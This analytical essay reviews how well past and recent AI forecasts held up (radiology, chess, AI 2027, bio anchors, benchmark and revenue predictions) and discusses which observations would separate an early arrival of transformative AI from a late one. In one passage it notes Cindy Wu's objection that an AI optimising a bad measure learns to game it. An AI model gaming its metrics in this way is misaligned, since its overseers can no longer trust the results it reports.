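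Hinton predicted how well AI would read scans, but his advice also assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once it read them better. That assumption ignored much of what happens when a hospital uses AI. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and in some cases perform procedures. AI tools have helped make imaging faster and cheaper, which has added to demand, and caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The tools can also slow radiologists down, because someone has to check which detections are real, as Curtis Langlotz of Stanford explains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

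According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton’s wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton now admits that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and overestimated the speed of change. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, marks his radiology forecast as missed because the number of radiologists grew. That growth shows his advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, but only direct comparisons on many kinds of scan could show whether AI reads images better than people do.

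Other forecasts are hard to score because their milestones are vague. Simon's forecast about psychology could hardly fail, since "qualitative statements" covers most of what psychologists write. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that long-range forecasts in many fields had often been too imprecise to judge for accuracy. Dario Amodei's forecasts are also hard to score. In 2023 he suggested that an AI that seemed like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. About eighteen months later, he wrote that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027. Critics said his deadline had stayed two or three years away, while defenders answered that talking like an educated person is much easier than doing original science. Neither side could prove its case, because Amodei had given no test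 for either milestone.

Amodei also predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code by the end of that year, and the Ledger lists this forecast as missed. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Whether the forecast has now come true depends on whose code he meant.

Forecasters may also benefit from predicting an early date. The AI researcher Patrick Winston told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce, he and his colleagues had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The heads of companies that need investors face a similar temptation. Almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk said that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. His missed dates don't prove that he exaggerated for money, since a sincere optimist could have made the same predictions, but they are a good reason to discount his next one.

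Incentives can also favour later dates. Researchers who predict AI in twenty years can claim their work is important, with little risk that the forecast will fail during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala mention this as a common explanation for the cluster in their data. A forecast of superhuman AI for 2027 can fail while the forecaster is still working.

### Late or still false

The table shows where the main forecasts stand at the end of 2026.

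| Forecast | Deadline | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be chess champion | 1967 | True in substance since 1997, thirty years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will prove an important new theorem | 1967 | True, decades late |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Still false |
| Minsky, 1967: few areas of intellect will remain beyond machines | "Within a generation", so the 1990s | Missed; people now dispute whether it is true |
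| Hinton, 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | False as a forecast about jobs; unsettled for image reading |
| Musk, 2015–2025: cars will soon drive themselves fully | Usually within about a year | Missed repeatedly, so any success would be late |
| Musk: AI will be smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Still false |
| Amodei, 2025: AI will write 90% of code | End of 2025 | Missed; close to true at leading AI companies |

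Several of these forecasters were wrong about the date but right, or nearly right, about what machines would eventually do. This reflects somewhat well on their understanding of AI, but their dates would still have misled anyone who planned around them. For example, a researcher who had sprinted to be ready by 1967 would have been exhausted thirty years before Deep Blue's victory.

The recent misses are smaller so far. By September 2026, the Ledger listed four of its five settled forecasts as missed. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true. Five forecasts are far too few for a reliable success rate, especially as the Ledger covers the most attention-grabbing ones.

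### The false-alarm argument

The case for discounting today's forecasts is that well-informed people have been just as confident before. Conversable Economist makes this case cautiously, arguing that Simon's optimism suggests leading experts may be so excited by advances in their field that they understate what remains to be done, though it doesn't prove that present optimism is baseless.

The more often forecasters raise false alarms, the less a new alarm should change anyone's estimate. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within five years, and thinks forecasters would sound the alarm 90% of the time if it were that close. If they would also sound it 10% of the time when it was not, hearing the alarm raises the chance to 50%. If they would sound it half the time when it was not, the chance rises only to about 17%. If they would sound it regardless of the evidence,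 the chance stays at 10%. A poor record can therefore make an alarm worthless, but it is no reason to expect AI later than one would have without the alarm.

In a 2016 post, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. He argued that there had been too few false alarms to count for much. Drawing on Muehlhauser's review, he saw one clear period of overestimation, before the mid-1970s, and thought there was a substantial chance he would have believed those forecasts himself. He thought researchers had been fairly cautious since then, but he still discounted their claims somewhat, mainly because people tend to be too enthusiastic about their own field. His point about the number of false alarms is weaker now, after Musk's and Amodei's missed dates.

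Another reply is that forecasters now have measurements. Simon had a handful of programs and no way of telling how far they were from a chess champion. Armstrong and Sotala thought experts were bad at predicting when AI would arrive partly because nobody had built such a machine, so they got no feedback. The AI Futures Project can compare its assumptions with METR's new results every few months. Formal models may also help. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded from five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous artificial intelligence predictions* that models did better than expert judgment.

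But some of the earlier forecasters had measured trends too. The three forecasts published between 1971 and 1992 all extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match estimates of the human brain's. Armstrong and Sotala object that this kind of argument works only if more of the same effort is enough to produce AI. If AI also needs new ideas, forecasters can't get a date from the trend, any more than mathematicians could predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis.

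METR's time horizon has a similar weakness, since nobody knows how long the horizon would have to be for an AI to count as an automated researcher. A forecast of next year's time horizon mostly needs a well-measured trend to continue, so the old failures are only a weak reason to distrust it. They are a better reason to distrust a date for superintelligence, which also depends on the unsolved part of the problem being much like the part AI has already solved. Simon and Newell went wrong by making the same assumption.

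## Why did many recent forecasts expect AI progress too late?

Unlike Herbert Simon and the other early optimists, most people who forecast AI in 2024 and 2025 expected progress to come later than it did. On some questions, they expected to wait decades for results that AI delivered within two years. Many of them had good data and long experience in the field, so ignorance doesn't explain the errors.

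### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts since early 2025 with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. When they promised something within six months, six to eighteen months would have been a good forecast.

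Many of the forecasts come from the panel that later gave 2050 as its median date for AI that outperforms most professionals. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Todd joined in August 2025, so he could score his own forecasts along with everyone else's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
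|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
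| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of problems from programming competitions. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both, so the typical panelist missed by more than the table shows. He did better on the time horizon, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 still looked on track in October. He may have overestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year.

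Superforecasters did badly despite having the best forecasting records. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament held by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In geopolitics, a forecaster who expects things to stay roughly as they are will usually be right, but that habit fails badly for a quantity that doubles every few months. It is only a guess that this habit caused their errors, but they had made a similar mistake before. In an earlier tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI went on to achieve on four benchmarks, while domain experts gave 24.6%, according to You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent*. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so these four underestimates are closer to one mistake than to four independent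 ones.

### The surprise in mathematics

The largest errors concerned mathematics. Katja Grace has led a big survey of AI researchers four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences took part in the December 2024 round. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. People had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has a $1 million reward.

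In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved another problem on the list, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on the list. The researchers had expected to wait about thirty years but waited only 21 months.

There were many other successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. On one day in October, OpenAI released 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of them solve the problem completely and another 27% solve special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model failed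 on about nine in ten. But each result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing, so trying 4,000 problems is not a great expense for a company of OpenAI's size.

Mathematicians had not expected this either. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of their responses, Tim Santens wrote that one of the results had seemed to him "complete science fiction".

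The AI researchers could give a median of 2054 and still think 2026 was possible. If the hazard rate had been constant, a 50% chance over thirty years would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026 and just under 7% by the end of 2027. Todd follows AI closely and considered himself more optimistic than most, yet his estimate for the end of 2027 was also 7%.

The institute's panel had been bolder about an easier milestone. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues point out that the experts disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance at around 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

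Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who got the timing nearly right. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as saying that world-class AI mathematicians would likely emerge within a year, a forecast the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but some bold forecasts will come true if people make enough of them. The same collection includes Elon Musk's equally confident forecast of superintelligence by the end of 2026.

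Todd attributes his error to expecting too large a gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new insight. Simon had made the opposite error, underestimating the gap between solved and unsolved problems.

### Forecasts that came closer

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) included many dated numbers in its scenario so that people could check it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the numbers for 2025 with reality and expressed the result as a pace. At a pace of 50%, progress that takes one month in the scenario takes two in the real world. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the overall pace at 65%, then raised this to about 75% by July as more data came in. In August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. So the scenario expected progress somewhat too early, while most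 other forecasts expected it too late.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, a period that starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 and 33 months become 32 and 51, so the period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 80%, the middle of the August range, it would run from June 2027 to September 2028. In February the group expected somewhat later dates than these because it thought computing power and research staff would grow more slowly. Its view had changed again by November, when Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario, which they called "very unexpected".

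The average pace combines predictions that were too fast with others that were too slow. The scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company does in the scenario. But its revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

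Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another group, whose benchmark forecasts were good. It consisted of 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who answered an AI Digest survey about what would happen in 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score that year was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. They underestimated progress on cybersecurity tasks (forecasting 62% when the result was 82%) and simple computer use (60% when it was 72.6%), and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified (88% when it was 80.9%).

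These people were unusually inclined to expect rapid change. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Yet they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, since the real figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many of the forecasters also seem to have expected revenue to double or triple in a year, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

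### The old trend and the wrong scale

AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. When Todd made forecasts, he often put them halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too low.

Small differences in growth rates matter a lot even over short periods. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, against about 210 days historically. Over the 500 days from that post to the start of 2027, the faster rate multiplies the time horizon by 13 and the slower rate by about 5. A forecaster who used a doubling time halfway between the two would expect a factor of 7 or 8, a little more than half of what the faster rate gives.

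Caution was reasonable when Todd made those forecasts, because some forecasts of faster progress had just failed. Greenblatt had earlier seen fairly strong arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August, but it had not happened. He concluded that progress was probably faster than the historical rate, but "not much faster". Even the AI Futures Project had underestimated progress again by April 2026, when Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that AI had improved at coding faster than they expected.

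Todd's other mistake was to treat equal gains in a benchmark score as equal amounts of progress. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so going from 10% to 20% covers the same distance as going from 2% to 4%. Going from 10% to 12% adds the same two points as going from 2% to 4%, but covers only about a quarter of the distance.

Suppose a benchmark score doubles every six months, rising from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and then 64% over two and a half years. Someone who sees the first rise and expects two more points every six months will forecast 12% for the date when the score reaches 64%. At first, doubling is almost impossible to tell apart from steady two-point gains, and the low scores make the benchmark look safely out of reach.

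Benchmark scores can't keep doubling once they pass 50%, and near the top forecasters can make the opposite error of expecting progress too early. Some respondents to the AI Digest's survey argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. They expected SWE-bench Verified to be almost solved by the end of 2025, but the top score had only reached 81% by then.

### Biological anchors

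Forecasts made before the boom went wrong for a different reason, which is easiest to see in the best-known one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing transformative AI would need and used that to estimate when it would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that she meant AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

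Cotra's model compares the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a human brain with the growing supply of computation. To estimate the requirement, she started from how much computation a human brain does. Nobody knew how much computation training would take, so she took a weighted average of several guesses, which she called biological anchors. One was the computation done by all animal brains over the whole of evolution. To estimate the supply, she forecast how much AI companies would spend, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how quickly better methods would reduce the computing needed for the same result (algorithmic progress). The product of these trends is called effective compute. Her median estimate for when the supply would meet the requirement was around 2050.

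Six years later, Scott Alexander reviewed the model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that much of it had held up. More computing did drive AI forward after 2020, and Cotra had roughly foreseen the huge spending on data centres. The anchors, which critics had mocked the most, made little difference because the highest and lowest cancelled out. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, but later data from Epoch AI put it at about 200%, meaning that each unit of computing could do three times as much as the year before.

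With a few smaller errors in the same direction, the model had effective compute growing 3.6 times a year, but it actually grew 10.7 times. In 2023 Tom Davidson had published a version that accounted for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox later put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version, the date moved to 2030.

A simplified calculation shows why the growth rate changes the forecast date so much. Alexander puts the distance to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow that much from 2020 at different rates. Cotra's growth rate of 3.6 times a year includes a factor of 1.3 from algorithms, which implies that computing itself grew about 2.8 times a year.

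| Inputs | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.8 × 1.3 = 3.6 | 21.6 | About 2042 |
| Only computing corrected | 3.6 × 1.3 = 4.7 | 17.9 | About 2038 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 2.8 × 3.0 = 8.4 | 13.0 | About 2033 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 × 3.0 = 10.7 (before rounding) | 11.7 | About 2032 |

The calculation leaves out the range of anchors and much else, so the dates themselves mean little. But correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress moves the date nearly nine years earlier, out of a total shift of about ten.

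Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her figure came mostly from a study of image recognition. By 2019, programs could match AlexNet, a famous system from 2012, with about 44 times less computation, so the amount needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would probably be slower than that, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. But matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and later research found that apparent progress is much slower on easy tasks, where people have already found most of the improvements, than on hard ones.

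One of Alexander's readers suspected that the estimate for this input was not the real problem. The reader suggested that social pressure might have favoured a respectable date in the 2050s, and that Cotra might have adjusted another input if this one had given an earlier date. In 2022, when Cotra moved her median to 2040, she listed about five changes, and the reader noted that none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so there had been other ways to reach an earlier date. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that looking into the history had made him believe this less, because Cotra had used the only suitable study. He added that rounding its figure up instead of down would still have given a date that was far too late. The simplified calculation supports this, since the study's own rate of roughly 70% a year gives a date of about 2038. Nobody can rule out unconscious bias,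 but a shortage of data seems enough to explain the mistake.

Cotra might not have been able to get better data on that one input in 2020, but she could have expressed more doubt about it. Her model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the median date forecast at the time Alexander wrote. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had criticised the model for using single values for key growth rates instead of ranges. If Cotra had allowed for growth rates anywhere from 30% to 200% a year, her median might still have been late, but her model would have given a much higher chance of arrival around 2030.

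### What forecasters got right

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected that AI would not yet have had a large effect on GDP or employment. They were right, even though AI became much more capable than they expected. Some were presumably right for the wrong reason, since they thought AI would be too weak to matter. Others thought that even very capable AI would take years to change an economy, and the evidence so far supports their view.

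Mathematics shows how large the delay can be. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results, though he had no doubt that some uses would follow if mathematicians absorbed the new ideas. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, said more generally that models become impressive as fast as people who expect transformative AI early predict, but useful only as fast as those who expect it late predict. The main evidence against him is that AI revenue has grown faster than either group expected.

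AI researchers haven't always expected progress too late, either. In 2016, Grace's first survey asked 352 of them about 32 milestones. Seven years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers and judged them "just right" overall. This kind of survey did well over that longer period, before progress sped up, though it missed badly on mathematics in 2024.

### From short-range errors to arrival dates

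An error about next year's benchmark scores can imply a large error about the arrival date, a small one or none. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 expected transformative AI in 2045, and AI then reached every benchmark score a year earlier than they expected. If this was a single jump and progress has returned to its old rate, the new date is 2044. If AI is now progressing twice as fast and will keep doing so, the wait falls from twenty years to ten, and the new date is 2035. But if the forecaster expected a long wait because of some obstacle that benchmarks don't measure, the date may not change.

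Many people who forecast late dates do have such an obstacle in mind. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that they often expect AI to automate AI research well before it matches top experts in other fields, because companies will struggle to collect data from those fields. Faster progress in AI research and high scores in mathematics or programming don't test that claim.

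The AI Digest's survey also suggests that the link is weak. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to beat human workers at everything by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast higher scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with the second very slightly ahead. So a good record on benchmarks for 2025 is weak evidence of whose arrival date to trust.

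Todd's table also contains less independent evidence than it appears to. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all rose quickly for much the same reason, so a forecaster who expected the faster trend to fade would have underestimated all three. The choice of period also matters, since a similar review in the summer of 2025, when many forecasters were moving their dates later, might have concluded that people had expected too much.

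The errors are still a reason to doubt some late dates. The panel's medians of 2050 and 2047 came from people who had underestimated AI on most of these measures and who answered before the results in mathematics. Anyone who relies on those medians should move them earlier, probably by several years, though the size of the change should depend on the reason for the late date. People who expected a long wait because AI lacked mathematical insight no longer have that reason, but those who expected companies to take decades to put capable AI to work still have theirs, because GDP and employment have so far changed as little as they predicted.

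## What observations would distinguish an early arrival from a late one?

Nearly everyone who follows AI closely expects its scores in mathematics and programming to keep rising, whether they expect transformative AI in 2028 or in 2045, so another record score does little to show who is right. An observation helps distinguish the two views to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other.

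### How far an observation should move a forecast

Suppose a funder gives early arrival a 40% chance and, for simplicity, treats every other date as late. The funder thinks AI companies have a 60% chance of making a particular kind of progress next year if AI will arrive early, and a 20% chance if it will arrive late. The progress is three times as likely under early arrival, so seeing it should triple the odds of early arrival from 40:60 to 120:60, or two to one, which is a probability of 67%.

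Not seeing such progress is also evidence. The chance of seeing none is 40% if AI will arrive early and 80% if it will arrive late, so the odds of early arrival halve from 40:60 to 20:60 and the probability falls to 25%. An observation that is likely either way hardly matters, however impressive it is. If it has a 95% chance if AI will arrive early and a 90% chance if it will arrive late, seeing it raises the funder's probability of early arrival from 40% to 41%.

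A second indicator often adds much less evidence than the first. Suppose AI sets a record on a mathematics benchmark and then on a programming benchmark, and each result, taken alone, is three times as likely under early arrival as under late arrival. If the results were unrelated, the second would triple the odds of early arrival from 2:1 to 6:1, raising the probability from 67% to 86%. But these scores tend to rise together. After the mathematics record, a programming record might have a 90% chance of following under early arrival and a 75% chance under late arrival. The second result would then be only 1.2 times as likely under early arrival, and would raise the probability from 67% to 71%.

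The same arithmetic, run backwards, shows how much weight a forecaster gave to some evidence. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at some software tasks that take a person years or even decades, provided the results were easy to check. This helped raise his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The update implies that he considered all the new evidence, taken together, a little more than twice as likely if automation would come by then than if it wouldn't. That ratio is modest given how capable he expected AI to become, and it makes sense only if AI could be that good at checkable software and still be far from automating research.

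### What the early view predicts

People who expect an early arrival mostly expect AI to speed up its own development. They therefore predict faster overall progress, not just more code per employee.

Faster work doesn't always mean faster progress. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls a researcher who said that some tasks that took a year during a machine-learning PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Those tasks sped up 365-fold, yet the pace of AI progress stayed roughly constant over the decade because the remaining problems had become harder. People who expect a late arrival think AI's help could follow the same pattern, with researchers still waiting for chips to run their experiments. A company might then replace its entire staff with AI and only double its pace.

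Even a real jump in pace can have more than one cause. When Anthropic released its Mythos model in 2026, its own index of AI ability showed about six months' worth of progress in three months. AI speeding up research could have caused that, but so could training a much bigger model, and Mythos was probably several times the size of its predecessor. Anthropic's staff used Mythos heavily in their research over the next two months, but progress returned to roughly its old rate. As Wiblin notes, two data points are too few to establish the cause, but they fit the bigger-model explanation better. METR's November estimate is stronger evidence because METR tried to separate the causes, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

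The early view also usually predicts that gains will spread from checkable tasks to messy ones. Companies train AI on checkable tasks by having it make many attempts, grading them with a program, and reinforcing whatever led to success. This works well for code and proofs but badly for running a business, where the results of a decision may take months to appear and even then nobody may be sure whether it was right. If training on code also makes AI much better at messy work, more of the same training could be enough. If it doesn't, AI could become superhuman at programming and remain mediocre at managing a shop. Wiblin thinks outsiders still have almost no idea how large this spillover is.

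Patel's current argument for an early date relies less on spillover. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he grants that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but thinks AI research is unusually easy to check. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematics problems it solves. He also commissioned a study of training methods from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data accounted for more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and machine-generated text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

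Cindy Wu objected to Patel that choosing a good measure takes most of the work, because an AI that optimises a bad one learns to game it. Patel answered that real advances in AI show up on many measures at once. That is a fair description of past advances, such as the design behind today's language models, which began as a way to improve translation and proved useful for almost everything. It is less reassuring about an automated researcher that optimises the measures themselves. But if Patel is even roughly right, AI could speed up its own development while still failing at messy work, so those failures would be weaker evidence for a late arrival than they seem.

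### Erdil's case for a late arrival

In 2025 Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, made one of the most detailed cases for a late date. His median estimate was that AI would automate all work people can do remotely in about twenty years, with roughly a 30% chance of this happening within ten.

He preferred to extrapolate revenue rather than benchmark scores, since nobody knows what score would mean that AI can do every remote job. He estimated that such jobs pay about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the revenue of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and, after inflation, at most twice more in the next 25 years.

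Erdil also doubted that better software alone could cause explosive progress. He thought a researcher's job was about as hard to automate as remote work in general, and that experiments would still need chips and data. He also expected AI's advantage over people in speed and cost to shrink as it took on work closer to what people evolved to do. Evolution shaped people to see, move and act in a changing world, but not to do arithmetic, so computers are billions of times faster at it. He put AI's advantage at about a thousandfold for translation and less than tenfold for tasks where an AI must act on its own.

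Evidence since then has gone against the part about cost. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis that found AI's cost stayed at around 3% of a person's as tasks grew longer. That analysis covers METR's software tasks, which are tidier than most jobs, so Erdil could still be right about the rest. He also suggested that AI revenue per chip might fall by 2030. But between December 2025 and July 2026, the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half. Customers probably wouldn't pay more for an old chip if its output were becoming less valuable, though rent is only an indirect measure of revenue.

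Erdil has also shifted somewhat toward expecting faster progress. In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, AI software would improve ten times as fast for several months without much more computing power. In November 2026 he gave Patel a 10–20% chance of a similar explosion within just three years. His median date for full automation, 2040, is still far later than Kokotajlo's dates, and their main disagreement is unresolved.

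### Learning on the job

In June 2025, before he changed his mind, Patel made a different argument for later dates on the site of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He said AI was hard to employ because it did not learn from experience as people do. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, which would never produce a saxophonist, however good the notes were. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get AI to help produce his podcast, and whatever it learned about his taste in one session was gone by the next.

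Patel put even odds on AI doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and on AI learning any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) adds an argument based on AI companies' spending on practice environments, which train AI in skills such as using a web browser or Excel. A company that expected to have an AI that learned like a person would have little reason to pay for these, since the AI could learn those skills at work.

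Kokotajlo replied that Patel had the order wrong. Once AI could outperform the best programmers, research would speed up, and an innovation that had seemed likely to take until 2032 might arrive that same year. Greenblatt thought the gap between AI and people was one of degree. AI was worse at judging its own work and needed more examples to learn from, but it was improving in both respects. He expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning on the job.

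If AI starts to learn on the job as people do, transformative AI is probably close, because what one copy learns in one job could be shared with all the others. Continued failure to learn this way would be weaker evidence of a late arrival, since people like Kokotajlo expect the ability to appear only shortly before transformative AI does.

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that the problem would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With about a month of the year left, that prediction appears to be wrong. In late November Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. He has still moved his forecast to an early date, because he no longer thinks this problem must be solved before AI can automate AI research.

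Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, is a newer kind of sceptic. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he agrees that AI will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run huge numbers of chips together. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Since he predicts faster engineering, reports of it are not evidence against his view. He would be wrong if AI came up with the important ideas itself, or if the extra experiments produced a new kind of system.

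### The limits expected around 2030

Many forecasters, whatever arrival date they expect, agree that effective compute can't keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, divides that growth into three parts. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms make the same amount of computing about three times as effective. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 each year.

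Spending is the part most likely to stop growing, because it can't keep increasing by 2.5 times a year without soon taking up an implausible share of the economy. Wiblin also points to a physical limit. The AI industry has expanded partly by taking chip and memory production away from phones, games and ordinary computers. By about 2030 there will be little left to take, and the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. Power supply is another constraint.

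A simple calculation shows how much this could slow progress. The last row assumes that algorithms also improve more slowly because researchers have fewer new chips for experiments.

| Conditions | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 | 2.9 years |
| Spending stops growing | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 4.6 years |
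| Spending stops growing and algorithms improve by half a year ago's level annually | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 8.5 years |

Patel concluded in 2025 that the chance of AGI in any given year would fall sharply after 2030. People who expect an early arrival also accept the limits but think AI will arrive before companies reach them, so the limits alone aren't evidence for a late arrival. But they make the next few years unusually informative. If companies reach the limits and AI still can't do most of AI research, the case for an early arrival will have lost its main mechanism and much of the growth it relies on. Genewein and colleagues think progress could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but could equally reach the natural limits of current methods by then.

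### Newman's two scenarios

In January 2025 the software engineer Steve Newman tried to predict what the public would see if AGI were coming early or late. He published his predictions as *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (Newman, 2025) and, for a second audience, as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs.

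In his slow scenario, bigger models bring smaller gains. AI becomes excellent only at self-contained problems with clear answers, and it struggles with problems that take people more than a few hours. Agents, systems that pursue a goal on their own over a long period, mostly disappoint, and commentators are still announcing "the year of the agent" well after 2030. AI makes researchers about twice as fast but doesn't produce the new ideas they need. By 2035 it matters about as much in daily life as the smartphone.

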